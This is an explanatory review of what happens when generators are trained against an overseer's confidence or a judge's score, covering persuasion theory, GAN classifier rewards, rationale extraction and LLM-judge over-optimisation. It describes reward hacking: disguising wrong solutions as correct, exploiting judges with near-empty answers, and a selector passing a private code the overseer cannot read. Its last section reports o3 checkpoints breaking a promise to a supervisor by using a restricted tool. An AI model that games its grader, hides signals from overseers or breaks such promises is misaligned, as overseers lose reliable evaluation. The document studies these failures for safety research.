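More informative outputs raise both the overseer's confidence and its accuracy. In 1951, David Blackwell defined one source of evidence as more informative than another if it lets every decision maker do at least as well, whatever the decision. His theorem, as Tamuz presents it, says this happens exactly when the poorer source is a *garbling* of the richer one, meaning that adding noise unrelated to the truth to the richer source could reproduce it. Every convex function of p then has at least as high an average under the richer source. Both max(p, 1 − p) and the entropy reward 1 − H(p) are convex, so a generator that starts to spell out steps it used to garble has at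 least as high an expected reward under either, and usually a higher one.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much depends on the reward. In its main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly to a judge who knows the design. The design that produces the most convictions flags every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the flagged defendants are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so 60% of all defendants are convicted. A generator that solves 30 out of 100 problems correctly and is rewarded for each accepted solution could do the same by making 30 of its 70 wrong solutions look exactly like its correct ones.

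| | Reveals nothing | Prosecutor's strategy | Reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions accepted | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average two-sided confidence | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Rewarding a model when the overseer accepts its solution gives it an incentive to disguise incorrect solutions as correct. Rewarding it with the overseer's score, meaning the probability the overseer assigns to the solution being correct, gives it no incentive to disguise or reveal errors, because under Bayes' rule the average score always equals the share of correct solutions. Rewarding the overseer's confidence in either direction, that the solution is correct or that it is incorrect, gives the model an incentive to reveal which it is. This follows from Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that revealing everything is optimal for a sender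 whenever the sender's payoff is a convex function of the receiver's belief.

### Where the argument breaks down

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, whereas a fixed overseer knows only how the generator used to write. Suppose a generator solves 60 of 100 problems correctly. At first it writes 48 correct and 4 incorrect solutions neatly, and the other 48 (12 correct and 36 incorrect) untidily. Using Bayes' rule, the overseer gives neat solutions a score of 48/52 ≈ 0.92 and untidy ones 12/48 = 0.25. It accepts the neat solutions, rejects the untidy ones and is right on 84 of the 100, as its scores imply.

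Then the generator learns to write every solution neatly. An overseer that knew about the change would score every solution at 0.60, and the generator's reward, which is the average two-sided confidence, would fall from 0.68 to 0.20. A fixed overseer scores every solution at 0.92, so the generator's reward rises to 0.85, even though the accuracy of the verdicts falls to 60%.

A generator can also change how often it is right, but the argument treats this rate as fixed, like the share of defendants who are guilty in the prosecutor's case. If the generator's solutions reveal nothing about whether they are correct, average two-sided confidence is 0.20 when it is right 60% of the time, and 0.90 when it is right either 95% or 5% of the time. So even a perfect Bayesian overseer with full knowledge of the generator rewards almost total failure as much as almost total success. Adding a reward for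 correctness solves this, but it requires labels again.

Real overseers don't follow Bayes' rule either. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that when a language-model judge has to choose among more than two answers, higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people. Li and colleagues found that a randomly chosen error by JEV had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 84% of the time when the two answers matched in style, and 76% of the time when the wrong answer was in the more elaborate style. This weakness is worrying when a generator is trained against the overseer, because elaborate presentation is one of the easier things for a generator to learn.

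### Guarantees when the outputs change

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on images increasingly different from the training data. The risk-coverage curves moved steadily further from the ideal, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Language models have the same problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on easy questions with a target error rate of 10%, then applied it to hard ones. A Qwen model was wrong on 23.3% of the hard questions it answered. A threshold set on hard questions was safe on easy ones but escalated nearly all of them.

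Old labels are still useful if the developer knows how the population has changed. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights each labelled example by how much more common it has become. For a generator, the weight is the probability that the new model writes a given output divided by the probability that the old one did. In the last section, rewarding two-sided confidence raised C from 10% to 16% of outputs, so C's weight is 1.6. With this weight, the old labels give the overseer's new error rate, which has also risen from 10% to 16%. The method assumes that an output's label stays the same, which is reasonable here because a wrong solution is wrong whichever model writes it.

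But weighting can't help with a kind of output the old generator never wrote, because there are no labelled examples of it to weight. The weights are also hard to use for long texts, because the ratio is multiplied over hundreds of words. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which reweights data in a similar way starting from a policy known to be safe, says that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities has held back practical use.

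*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that a guarantee that holds under arbitrary change must either assume some structure or allow the system to abstain. An overseer could avoid all errors by escalating everything, so Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, required a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage together. They prove that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both in every case, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with exact weights and eight with weights estimated from data, and it broke no guarantee either way. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact broke its guarantee in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, their method certified nothing.

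### Recalibrating during training

A developer can label fresh outputs after each round of training, instead of reweighting old labels, and use the new labels to correct the overseer's scores. In the earlier example, fresh labels would show that neat solutions are now right 60% of the time. The overseer would lower the score for neat solutions from 0.92 to 0.60 and, under most thresholds, escalate all of them. This removes the reward for neatness, but the overseer still can't tell the correct neat solutions from the incorrect ones. Rabanser and Papernot's result implies that it would need new evidence or a better way of reading the solutions to do so.

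The correction may not last either. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that judge robots' behaviour, argues that training moves a robot's behaviour towards the cases its verifier gets wrong, so a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that the usual statistical guarantees for independent examples do not apply, because each update depends on earlier data and determines what data comes next.

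Some methods do allow for this feedback. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) recalibrates repeatedly in settings where predictions change what they predict, and gives guarantees that hold throughout the process. Its experiments concern credit defaults. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two weaker kinds of result. The first is that repeated calibration eventually settles if a *contraction condition* holds, meaning that each adjustment leads to a smaller one. For example, if the developer raises the threshold by 0.04 and the scores of the generator's wrong outputs then rise by 0.02, the next increases in the threshold are 0.02, 0.01 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.08. If those scores rise as much as the threshold each time, the process doesn't settle until the overseer escalates everything. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that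 they rise by less. The second kind of result limits the average error rate over a long run, but that average can be 5% over 20 rounds even if all the errors fall in one round and every decision in that round is wrong.

The labels also have to come from somewhere other than the overseer. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained an image generator against its own built-in verifier for five rounds of 2,000 steps each. After each round, the researchers updated the verifier on new images it had labelled itself. Each update briefly improved the verifier's agreement with an outside panel, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

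An overseer can stay well calibrated while a model trains against it, at least over short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using a calibrated judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. It compared that reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers from a training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, and the judge needed no recalibration. This is good evidence that a well-calibrated overseer can withstand some training pressure, though 100 steps with a small model is a mild test. The reward also differed from two-sided confidence, which would reward answers the judge was confident were wrong as well as those it was confident were right.

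Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies again once training stops, because the generator's outputs to a given population of prompts no longer change. The developer has to set the threshold using fresh labelled outputs from the final model. If the threshold is already fixed and a random sample of decided cases contains no errors, 59 labels are enough to show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%, and 299 are enough to show that it is below 1%. That many labels are easy to collect for school maths, but much harder to collect for work that nobody can check reliably, which is where developers most want to rely on the overseer's confidence.

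## What did earlier generators learn when rewarded for a classifier's certainty?

Researchers rewarded image generators for a classifier's certainty years before anyone tried it on language models. The image experiments are useful because a person can see at a glance whether a picture shows a dog, whatever probability the classifier assigns. Experiments on text exposed a different problem, which is that a classifier trained together with the generator can become certain and right for reasons that no reader could follow.

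### Certainty as the generator's only goal

In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator's reward comes from fooling the second network. Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed the second network's task from "real or generated?" to "which of K classes?", without saying what the classes were. In this system, CatGAN, the classifier maximises

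H(average verdict on real images) − average H(verdict on a real image) + average H(verdict on a generated image)

and the generator maximises

H(average verdict on generated images) − average H(verdict on a generated image)

Here a verdict is a list of K class probabilities, and H is its entropy. The classifier learns to be certain about each real image, to use all the classes equally, and to be uncertain about generated images. The generator learns to produce images that the classifier assigns to one class with certainty, and to spread them evenly over the classes.

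CatGAN's generator learned to produce images of handwritten digits and faces that Springenberg judged to be of high visual quality, even though its objective has no term for realism. The classifier is continually trained to be uncertain about generated images, so it classifies one confidently only if it has trouble distinguishing that image from a real one.

Training the classifier against a generator also made it more accurate. With 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, CatGAN's classifier got 1.9% of test digits wrong, compared with 16.2% for the same system without a generator. In preliminary experiments, Springenberg had noticed that digits can be split neatly into ten classes by using two or three classes for common noise patterns and grouping several real digits in one class. A classifier can be certain about such classes, but they are useless for reading the digits.

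### The same reward with a fixed classifier

The *Inception Score*, which Salimans and colleagues proposed in 2016 for comparing image generators, is almost the same formula:

Inception Score = exp( average KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the prediction for image x from Inception v3, a network that assigns photographs probabilities across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and p(y) is the average prediction over all the generated images. The score is high if each prediction is confident and the predictions vary between images. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that its logarithm equals H(y) − H(y|x), the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is CatGAN's generator objective. The score ranges from 1, when every image gets the same prediction, to 1,000, when every prediction is certain and all the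 classes are equally common.

Inception v3, however, doesn't change in response to the generator. Barratt and Sharma started with images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and gave each one a target class, going through all 1,000 classes in order. They then repeatedly moved every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for that class, until the image stopped changing. The resulting images had an Inception Score of 900.15, when the best published scores were around 10, but looked no more natural than before. Images that started as random noise scored 986.10.

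Barratt and Sharma changed each image directly, using the classifier's *gradient*, which shows how each pixel affects the output. A generator trained by reinforcement learning usually receives only the score and has to search by trial and error, so it would find such images more slowly. But Barratt and Sharma warn that researchers who only use the Inception Score to choose between models also drift towards such images, though over a longer period.

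The score can mislead even without manipulation. In *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) applied the Inception network to real CIFAR-10 photographs. The average entropy of its predictions was 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds. A generator rewarded for low-entropy predictions would therefore score higher for a perfect truck than for a perfect bird.

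### Why classifiers are confident far from their data

Most classifiers first compute a raw number for each class, called a *logit*. They then raise e to the power of each logit and divide by the total to get probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.665. Multiplying all three logits by 10 keeps the classes in the same order but raises that probability to 0.99995.

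Moving an input away from the training data tends to increase the scale of its logits. Many image classifiers are built from units, such as ReLUs, that make the network linear within each of many regions of the input space. An input moving in a straight line away from the data eventually enters a region and stays there, and the gaps between its logits then usually grow in proportion to the distance. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that under mild conditions the top probability approaches 1 in almost every direction.

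Even a perfect classifier can behave this way. Barratt and Sharma give an example in which each data point is a single number x from one of two equally common classes, with averages of −1 and +1 and a variance of 2. The best possible classifier gives the second class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). That is 0.73 at x = 1, the centre of the class, and 0.99995 at x = 10, more than six standard deviations from the centre, where real data almost never occur. The generator with the highest Inception Score produces only points at minus and plus infinity. The classifier's probabilities are correct, but they only compare the two classes and don't measure whether a point looks like either one. An overseer that scores solutions as acceptable or unacceptable can likewise give an extreme score to text unlike anything it was trained on.

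Pixel values are bounded, and classifiers aren't confident about every strange image. Barratt and Sharma found that Inception's predictions for images of random pixels had an average entropy of 6.5 bits out of a possible 10, compared with 2.0 bits for real ImageNet photographs. So nonsense images that get confident classifications are rare among random images, but training a generator against a classifier searches for them.

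In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used simulated evolution, repeatedly altering images and keeping those with the highest class probabilities. This produced images of static and abstract patterns that the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. When they retrained the networks with these images as an extra class and searched again, the ImageNet classifier was much harder to fool, but the digit classifier was fooled just as confidently as before, even after many rounds. Hein and colleagues instead trained classifiers to have low confidence on noise and on the nearby images that raised their confidence most. This greatly reduced confidence far from the training data, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

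### Generators that avoid the difficult cases

Most image researchers combined the classifier's reward with a reward for realism. *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016) introduced the best-known version, AC-GAN. Its generator receives a class label along with its random numbers, and it maximises

realism + λ · average log C(requested class | image)

where C is the classifier's probability. The realism term should rule out the nonsense images of the previous section, since the second network would recognise them as generated. What it doesn't prevent is the generator dropping realistic images that are hard to classify.

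*Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) credits Shu and colleagues with discovering that AC-GAN produces too few images near class boundaries, and demonstrates this with two groups of handwritten digits. Half of group A are ones, half of group B are twos, and the rest of both groups are zeros, so no classifier can tell which group a zero came from. As Gong and colleagues raised λ, the weight on the classification loss, AC-GAN produced fewer zeros.

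A one or a two can receive a reward of log 1 = 0, while a zero receives log 0.5 = −0.69. By Lambert's formula for a generator under a KL penalty, this reward reduces zeros from 50% of the output to 33% when β = 1 and to 3% when β = 0.2. AC-GAN has a different penalty, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Every remaining digit is realistic and correctly labelled, and the average confidence has risen, but zeros have nearly disappeared when β = 0.2.

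Hou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, prove where the bias comes from. If P is the distribution of real images with their labels and Q the distribution of generated ones, then rewarding the generator with an ideal classifier's log-probability is equivalent to minimising

KL(Q_XY ‖ P_XY) − KL(Q_X ‖ P_X) + H_Q(Y|X)

The first term is the one a developer wants, because it brings generated images and labels closer to real ones. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards the generator for making its images, considered without their labels, less like real ones. The third is the uncertainty about a generated image's label, and minimising it pushes images away from the boundaries between classes. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) adds two examples in which the bias remains even when the generator's objective reaches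 its exact optimum.

Several remedies remove the incentive to be easier to classify than real data:

- Gong and colleagues add a second classifier that learns only from generated images, and they penalise the generator when this classifier succeeds.
- Hou and colleagues give each class two labels, such as "real dog" and "generated dog", and pay the generator only for images that look like real dogs.
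- Chen, Li and Lin (2021), in *A Unified View of cGANs with and without Classifiers*, use the classification task to train the network that judges images, but don't pay the generator for classifiability directly. On a 200-class set of small photographs, their generated images were closer to real ones than AC-GAN's, with a distance of 18.8 compared with 29.5 on a standard measure.

All three depend on real images that show how ambiguous each class should be. Developers of language models seldom have an equivalent, such as a collection of good answers with the right share of borderline cases.

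Certainty rewards can still be useful alongside a reward for variety. In *MGPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a modern image generator to produce small training sets for new classifiers. One reward was a fixed classifier's log-probability for the requested class, and another encouraged images that covered the full range of real examples. They then trained new classifiers on ten generated images per class and tested them on real photographs from ten similar-looking classes. Accuracy was 34.7% without either reward, 37.0% with the certainty reward, 36.8% with the coverage reward and 40.9% with both. The certainty reward therefore made the images more useful for training classifiers that the generator had never trained against, although the gain from that reward alone was small.

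### What the classifier learns from generated images

CatGAN's classifier was trained to be uncertain about generated images, while Inception v3 was not trained on them. A third option is to train the classifier to assign each generated image to the class the generator was meant to produce, as the original AC-GAN did. Zhou and colleagues compared all three options on CIFAR-10, using an otherwise similar generator.

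| What the classifier learns from generated images | Inception Score (higher is better) | AM Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.41 | 0.17 |
| To agree with the intended class | 6.48 | 0.43 |
| To be uncertain about the class | 8.56 | 0.10 |

Zhou and colleagues' own measure, the AM Score, rewards a realistic balance of classes and confident predictions from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Both scores come from classifiers that were not used in the training, so they show whether images that one classifier labelled confidently were also labelled confidently by others. Teaching the classifier to agree gave the worst results on both. Zhou and colleagues argue that this happens because a classifier trained to recognise the generator's flawed images gives the generator less guidance towards real ones.

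With the classifier that learned nothing, images within at least one class instead became nearly identical. Their similarity was 0.61 on a standard measure, compared with 0.39 with the classifier that learned to be uncertain. A fixed classifier gives every copy of a clear truck image the same reward, so it doesn't discourage repetition. Agreement did prevent this collapse, but so did reducing the weight of the classifier's reward tenfold.

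### Robust classifiers as targets

Another approach is to make the classifier harder to exploit before the generator sees it. An ordinary classifier is trained to minimise its average loss on the training images. An *adversarially robust* classifier is trained to minimise

average over images of the largest loss(x + δ, y) for any small change δ

so it has to classify each image correctly even after the most damaging small change to its pixels. Such a classifier can't rely on faint patterns that a small change could erase.

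In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted images to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class, much as Barratt and Sharma had done with Inception. They started from blurry random images with the average colours and shapes of the class. This produced recognisable pictures of the requested object, although no part of the system had been trained to generate images. Doing the same with an ordinary classifier produces changes that people can't see or that mean nothing to them.

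Their pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. Real training photographs scored 331.9, far below the altered images' scores of around 900. But their pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer from one classifier to another. So part of the agreement between classifiers may come from shared weaknesses.

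In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) tested the same idea on a diffusion model, which starts with noise and removes it step by step. In *classifier guidance*, each step also moves the image in the direction that raises the probability of the requested class. This puts pressure on the images similar to that of training, but the generator's weights stay fixed. Kawar and colleagues point out that a classifier can have high accuracy and low training loss and still have arbitrarily misleading gradients. They compared an ordinary classifier with a robust one.

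| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (how many generated images look real) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (how much of the real variety appears) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |

People shown pairs of images preferred those made with the robust classifier. Their judgement matters because, as Kawar and colleagues note, guidance can improve measures such as FID by exploiting the network used to compute them. The ordinary classifier still provided most of the improvement in FID, probably because the diffusion model kept the images close to real ones. Both classifiers reduced the variety of images, the robust one more so.

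The contrast between robust and ordinary classifiers shows that maximising a classifier's confidence doesn't have to produce nonsense. The outcome depends on which features raise that confidence, and adversarial training can change them. In the earlier linear example, this would be like reducing the overseer's weight on tone so that improving soundness becomes the easier way to raise the score.

Santurkar and colleagues' work doesn't show that a robust overseer would be safe to train against. Their ImageNet classifier was right only 45% of the time, so a classifier can be a good target for a generator even if it often misclassifies real images. Its training also covered only small changes to real images, while a generator can make large ones. When they trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, one version relied on the background, and raising its "zebra" score changed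 the scenery instead of the animal. The most important difference is that a picture of a dog only has to look like a dog, whereas a solution that looks correct can be wrong. A robust overseer might reject meaningless text and still accept solution C to the paint problem, which has neat steps but a division error.

### When the generator and the classifier cooperate

In the image experiments, the classifier's certainty usually went wrong by being misplaced or by driving out ambiguous cases. *Rationale extraction* shows that a classifier can be certain and correct and still be useless as a check. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a text classifier to show which words justified its verdict. They trained two networks together. The first, here called the selector, reads a whole beer review and picks a few words. The second sees only those words and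 predicts the rating. Both networks minimise

prediction error + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The selector learned to select words without labels showing which ones were relevant. About 96% of the words it selected about a beer's appearance were in passages that people had marked as relevant.

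But the objective doesn't require the selected words to be evidence. The selector receives the whole review, so it can predict the label itself and then signal it to the classifier. For example, it could keep a comma whenever the review is negative and the word "the" whenever it is positive, and the classifier would soon learn what each one means. This is a *private code*, a signal that lets the classifier predict the label but carries none of the evidence a reader would look for.

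The sentence "The head is thin, and the beer looks murky" shows the difference. The scores here are invented, and each is the estimated probability that the review is positive.

| Words kept | Score from the classifier trained with the selector | Score from a classifier trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| "thin", "murky" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "," | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The generator gets more reward for using the private code than for giving evidence, because the code is shorter and less ambiguous. The classifier's confidence is also justified, so neither a calibration test nor the signed margin would reveal a problem. But the classifier no longer provides an independent check on the selector. It has no other source of information, so if the selector misjudges one review in ten, the classifier confidently repeats those mistakes.

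The selector and classifier can develop a code during training even if neither starts with one. Early on, the selector's choices are nearly random, and by chance it may keep commas slightly more often in negative reviews. The classifier learns this correlation, and the selector is then rewarded for strengthening it. The classifier rarely sees words such as "murky", so it doesn't learn what they mean, and a selector that began to choose them would at first be penalised.

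Yu, Chang and colleagues identified this failure in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues found it in a wider family of methods that train a selector and a classifier together. They show that a single kept feature can convey the whole prediction, since the choice of feature is itself a signal. In a 100-word review, the choice of which word to keep could distinguish 100 labels, and a verdict of positive or negative needs only two.

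### Making the selection carry evidence

Yu and colleagues' main remedy is a third network trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is penalised unless this network does worse than the main classifier by a set margin. If the selector keeps only the comma, the third network can easily predict the label from leftover words such as "thin" and "murky". The selector can reduce its penalty by keeping those words. This works only if the length limit leaves room for all the evidence, which it may not when a long review repeats the same opinion many times.

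Jethani and colleagues prevent the classifier from learning the code by training it on randomly chosen parts of each input before they train the selector against it. The classifier therefore learns what each part normally indicates. A comma is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the classifier gives it a score near 0.50 and the selector gains nothing by keeping it. They also use a similar, independently trained classifier to test the selections of other methods. This is the same precaution as showing a generator's new outputs to an overseer that took no part in the generator's training.

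An independent classifier doesn't remove every kind of signalling. Suppose a hostile review contains one positive remark, "nice label". A selector that has wrongly classified the review as positive can keep only those words, and an independent classifier will then classify it as positive too. The words are real evidence, but the selector chose them because of a verdict it had already reached using words it then hid. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) proved in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* that existing tests, including Jethani and colleagues', don't reliably rank selections free of such signalling above those that contain it. They also found it in explanations of sentiment written by a language model that had been instructed to avoid it.

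In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) deal with selective quotation by adding an opponent. They train a classifier, Arthur, with two selectors. Merlin picks parts of the input that should lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks parts that should lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection and may answer "don't know".

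Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. Merlin convinces Arthur that 475 of the positive reviews are positive, and Morgana convinces him that ten of the negative ones are positive. If Morgana finds a convincing passage wherever one exists, 485 reviews contain such a passage, and 98% of them are positive. Now suppose Merlin and Arthur use a comma to mean "positive". Nearly every negative review contains a comma, so Morgana can convince Arthur that almost all 500 are positive, and the figure falls to 49%. Arthur has to stop trusting commas, so Merlin can no longer use the code. Selective quotation fails for the same reason. If Arthur trusted "nice label", Morgana could look for that phrase in hostile reviews.

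The guarantee is weaker for individual passages. In an extreme case, each of the 475 positive reviews has its own convincing word, and each of the ten negative reviews contains all 475. Any one of those words then appears in one positive review and ten negative ones, so it is poor evidence of a positive review, even though 98% of the reviews with a convincing word are positive. Wäldchen and colleagues' bound includes a term for this imbalance, which is hard to measure in real data. The bound also depends on how well Morgana searches compared with Merlin. If Merlin uses commas and Morgana never tries them, Arthur's measured error rate stays low while Merlin and Arthur keep using commas as a private code.

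## What happens when a language model is rewarded for a judge's score or for its own certainty?

Developers who train a language model on open-ended tasks usually reward it for high scores from a fixed judge, just as Barratt and Sharma kept their image classifier fixed. Some use no judge and reward the model for being certain of its own words. Both rewards can improve a model for a while but are prone to over-optimisation.

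### How selecting for a high score selects errors

The simplest way to put pressure on a judge is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the generator writes n answers and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 above average. Only half of that is quality, because a high score is equally good evidence of a good answer and of a generous mistake. In general, if quality and error both average zero and are normally distributed,

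expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that under this formula true quality never falls, but only rises more slowly than the score. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors are larger or more lopsided than the formula assumes. For example, suppose a judge scores every answer without error except for one kind, an exploit, which always gets the top score. Exploits are of average quality and make up one in 1,000 outputs.

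| Answers sampled (n) | Distance from the starting model | Chance that an exploit is among them | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | >99.9% | <0.01 |

This judge is right about 99.9% of outputs, yet with enough sampling it chooses an exploit almost every time.

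The distance in the table is the KL divergence, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An answer that outscores a share u of the generator's outputs becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as common after selection. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats for n = 16.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model define true quality and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

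best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α measures how quickly quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. A KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the quality available at a given distance.

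Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much preference data a developer needs. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes data a weak defence. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Their measurements fitted a curve of this shape closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a generator, so their experiments leave out whatever new answers a generator might learn to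 write.

### Judges that are language models

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against. When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered that such a judge can be easy to fool. The generator's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens of generic text that solved nothing, and the judge kept accepting them. In later tests, GPT-4o accepted some near-empty answers up to 35% of the time, and several open models accepted them more than half the time. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones.

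Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's weaknesses a generator would exploit first by multiplying how often the generator already produces each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. If one kind makes up 2% of outputs and the judge accepts 60% of them, it earns rewards on 1.2% of outputs. A kind that makes up 1% of outputs and is accepted 90% of the time earns rewards on only 0.9%, so the generator should exploit the first kind sooner. In the main experiments, 12 training runs ended in exploitation. The kind with the highest product came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

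The model exploited the judge only on hard questions. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer's normalised reward is 2.47, compared with 0.35 for each accepted answer when the judge accepts seven. Most honest attempts at hard questions fail, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts can be the only one rewarded.

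Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the generator to produce the worthless answers occasionally. Without this, only 19 of 174,760 answers were of the kinds they studied, and their small generator exploited nothing in 300 training steps. Their results therefore help predict what a generator exploits first, but are weaker evidence of how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training. The results are also a reason for caution about choosing judges by accuracy. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the other was exploited in one.

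Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score seem to help, but reading the outputs casts doubt on the benefit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning, most generators eventually got their maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

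When the smaller judges were also trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores kept rising. But the best-scoring generator had learned to write text that misled model judges into approving outputs that did not do what the user had asked. The researchers read about 100 of its outputs, and all of them used this strategy. Warning the gold judge about it didn't help. The weak generator had found confident errors shared by stronger judges, including GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training and preferred the outputs to a standard model's creative writing about 90% of the time.

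### Models that follow the grader

A generator can exploit a judge without representing it, because training made certain outputs more common. It might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

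A model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and manuals, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but they could complete their task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

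| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In preliminary tests where they described only one party's, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was following.

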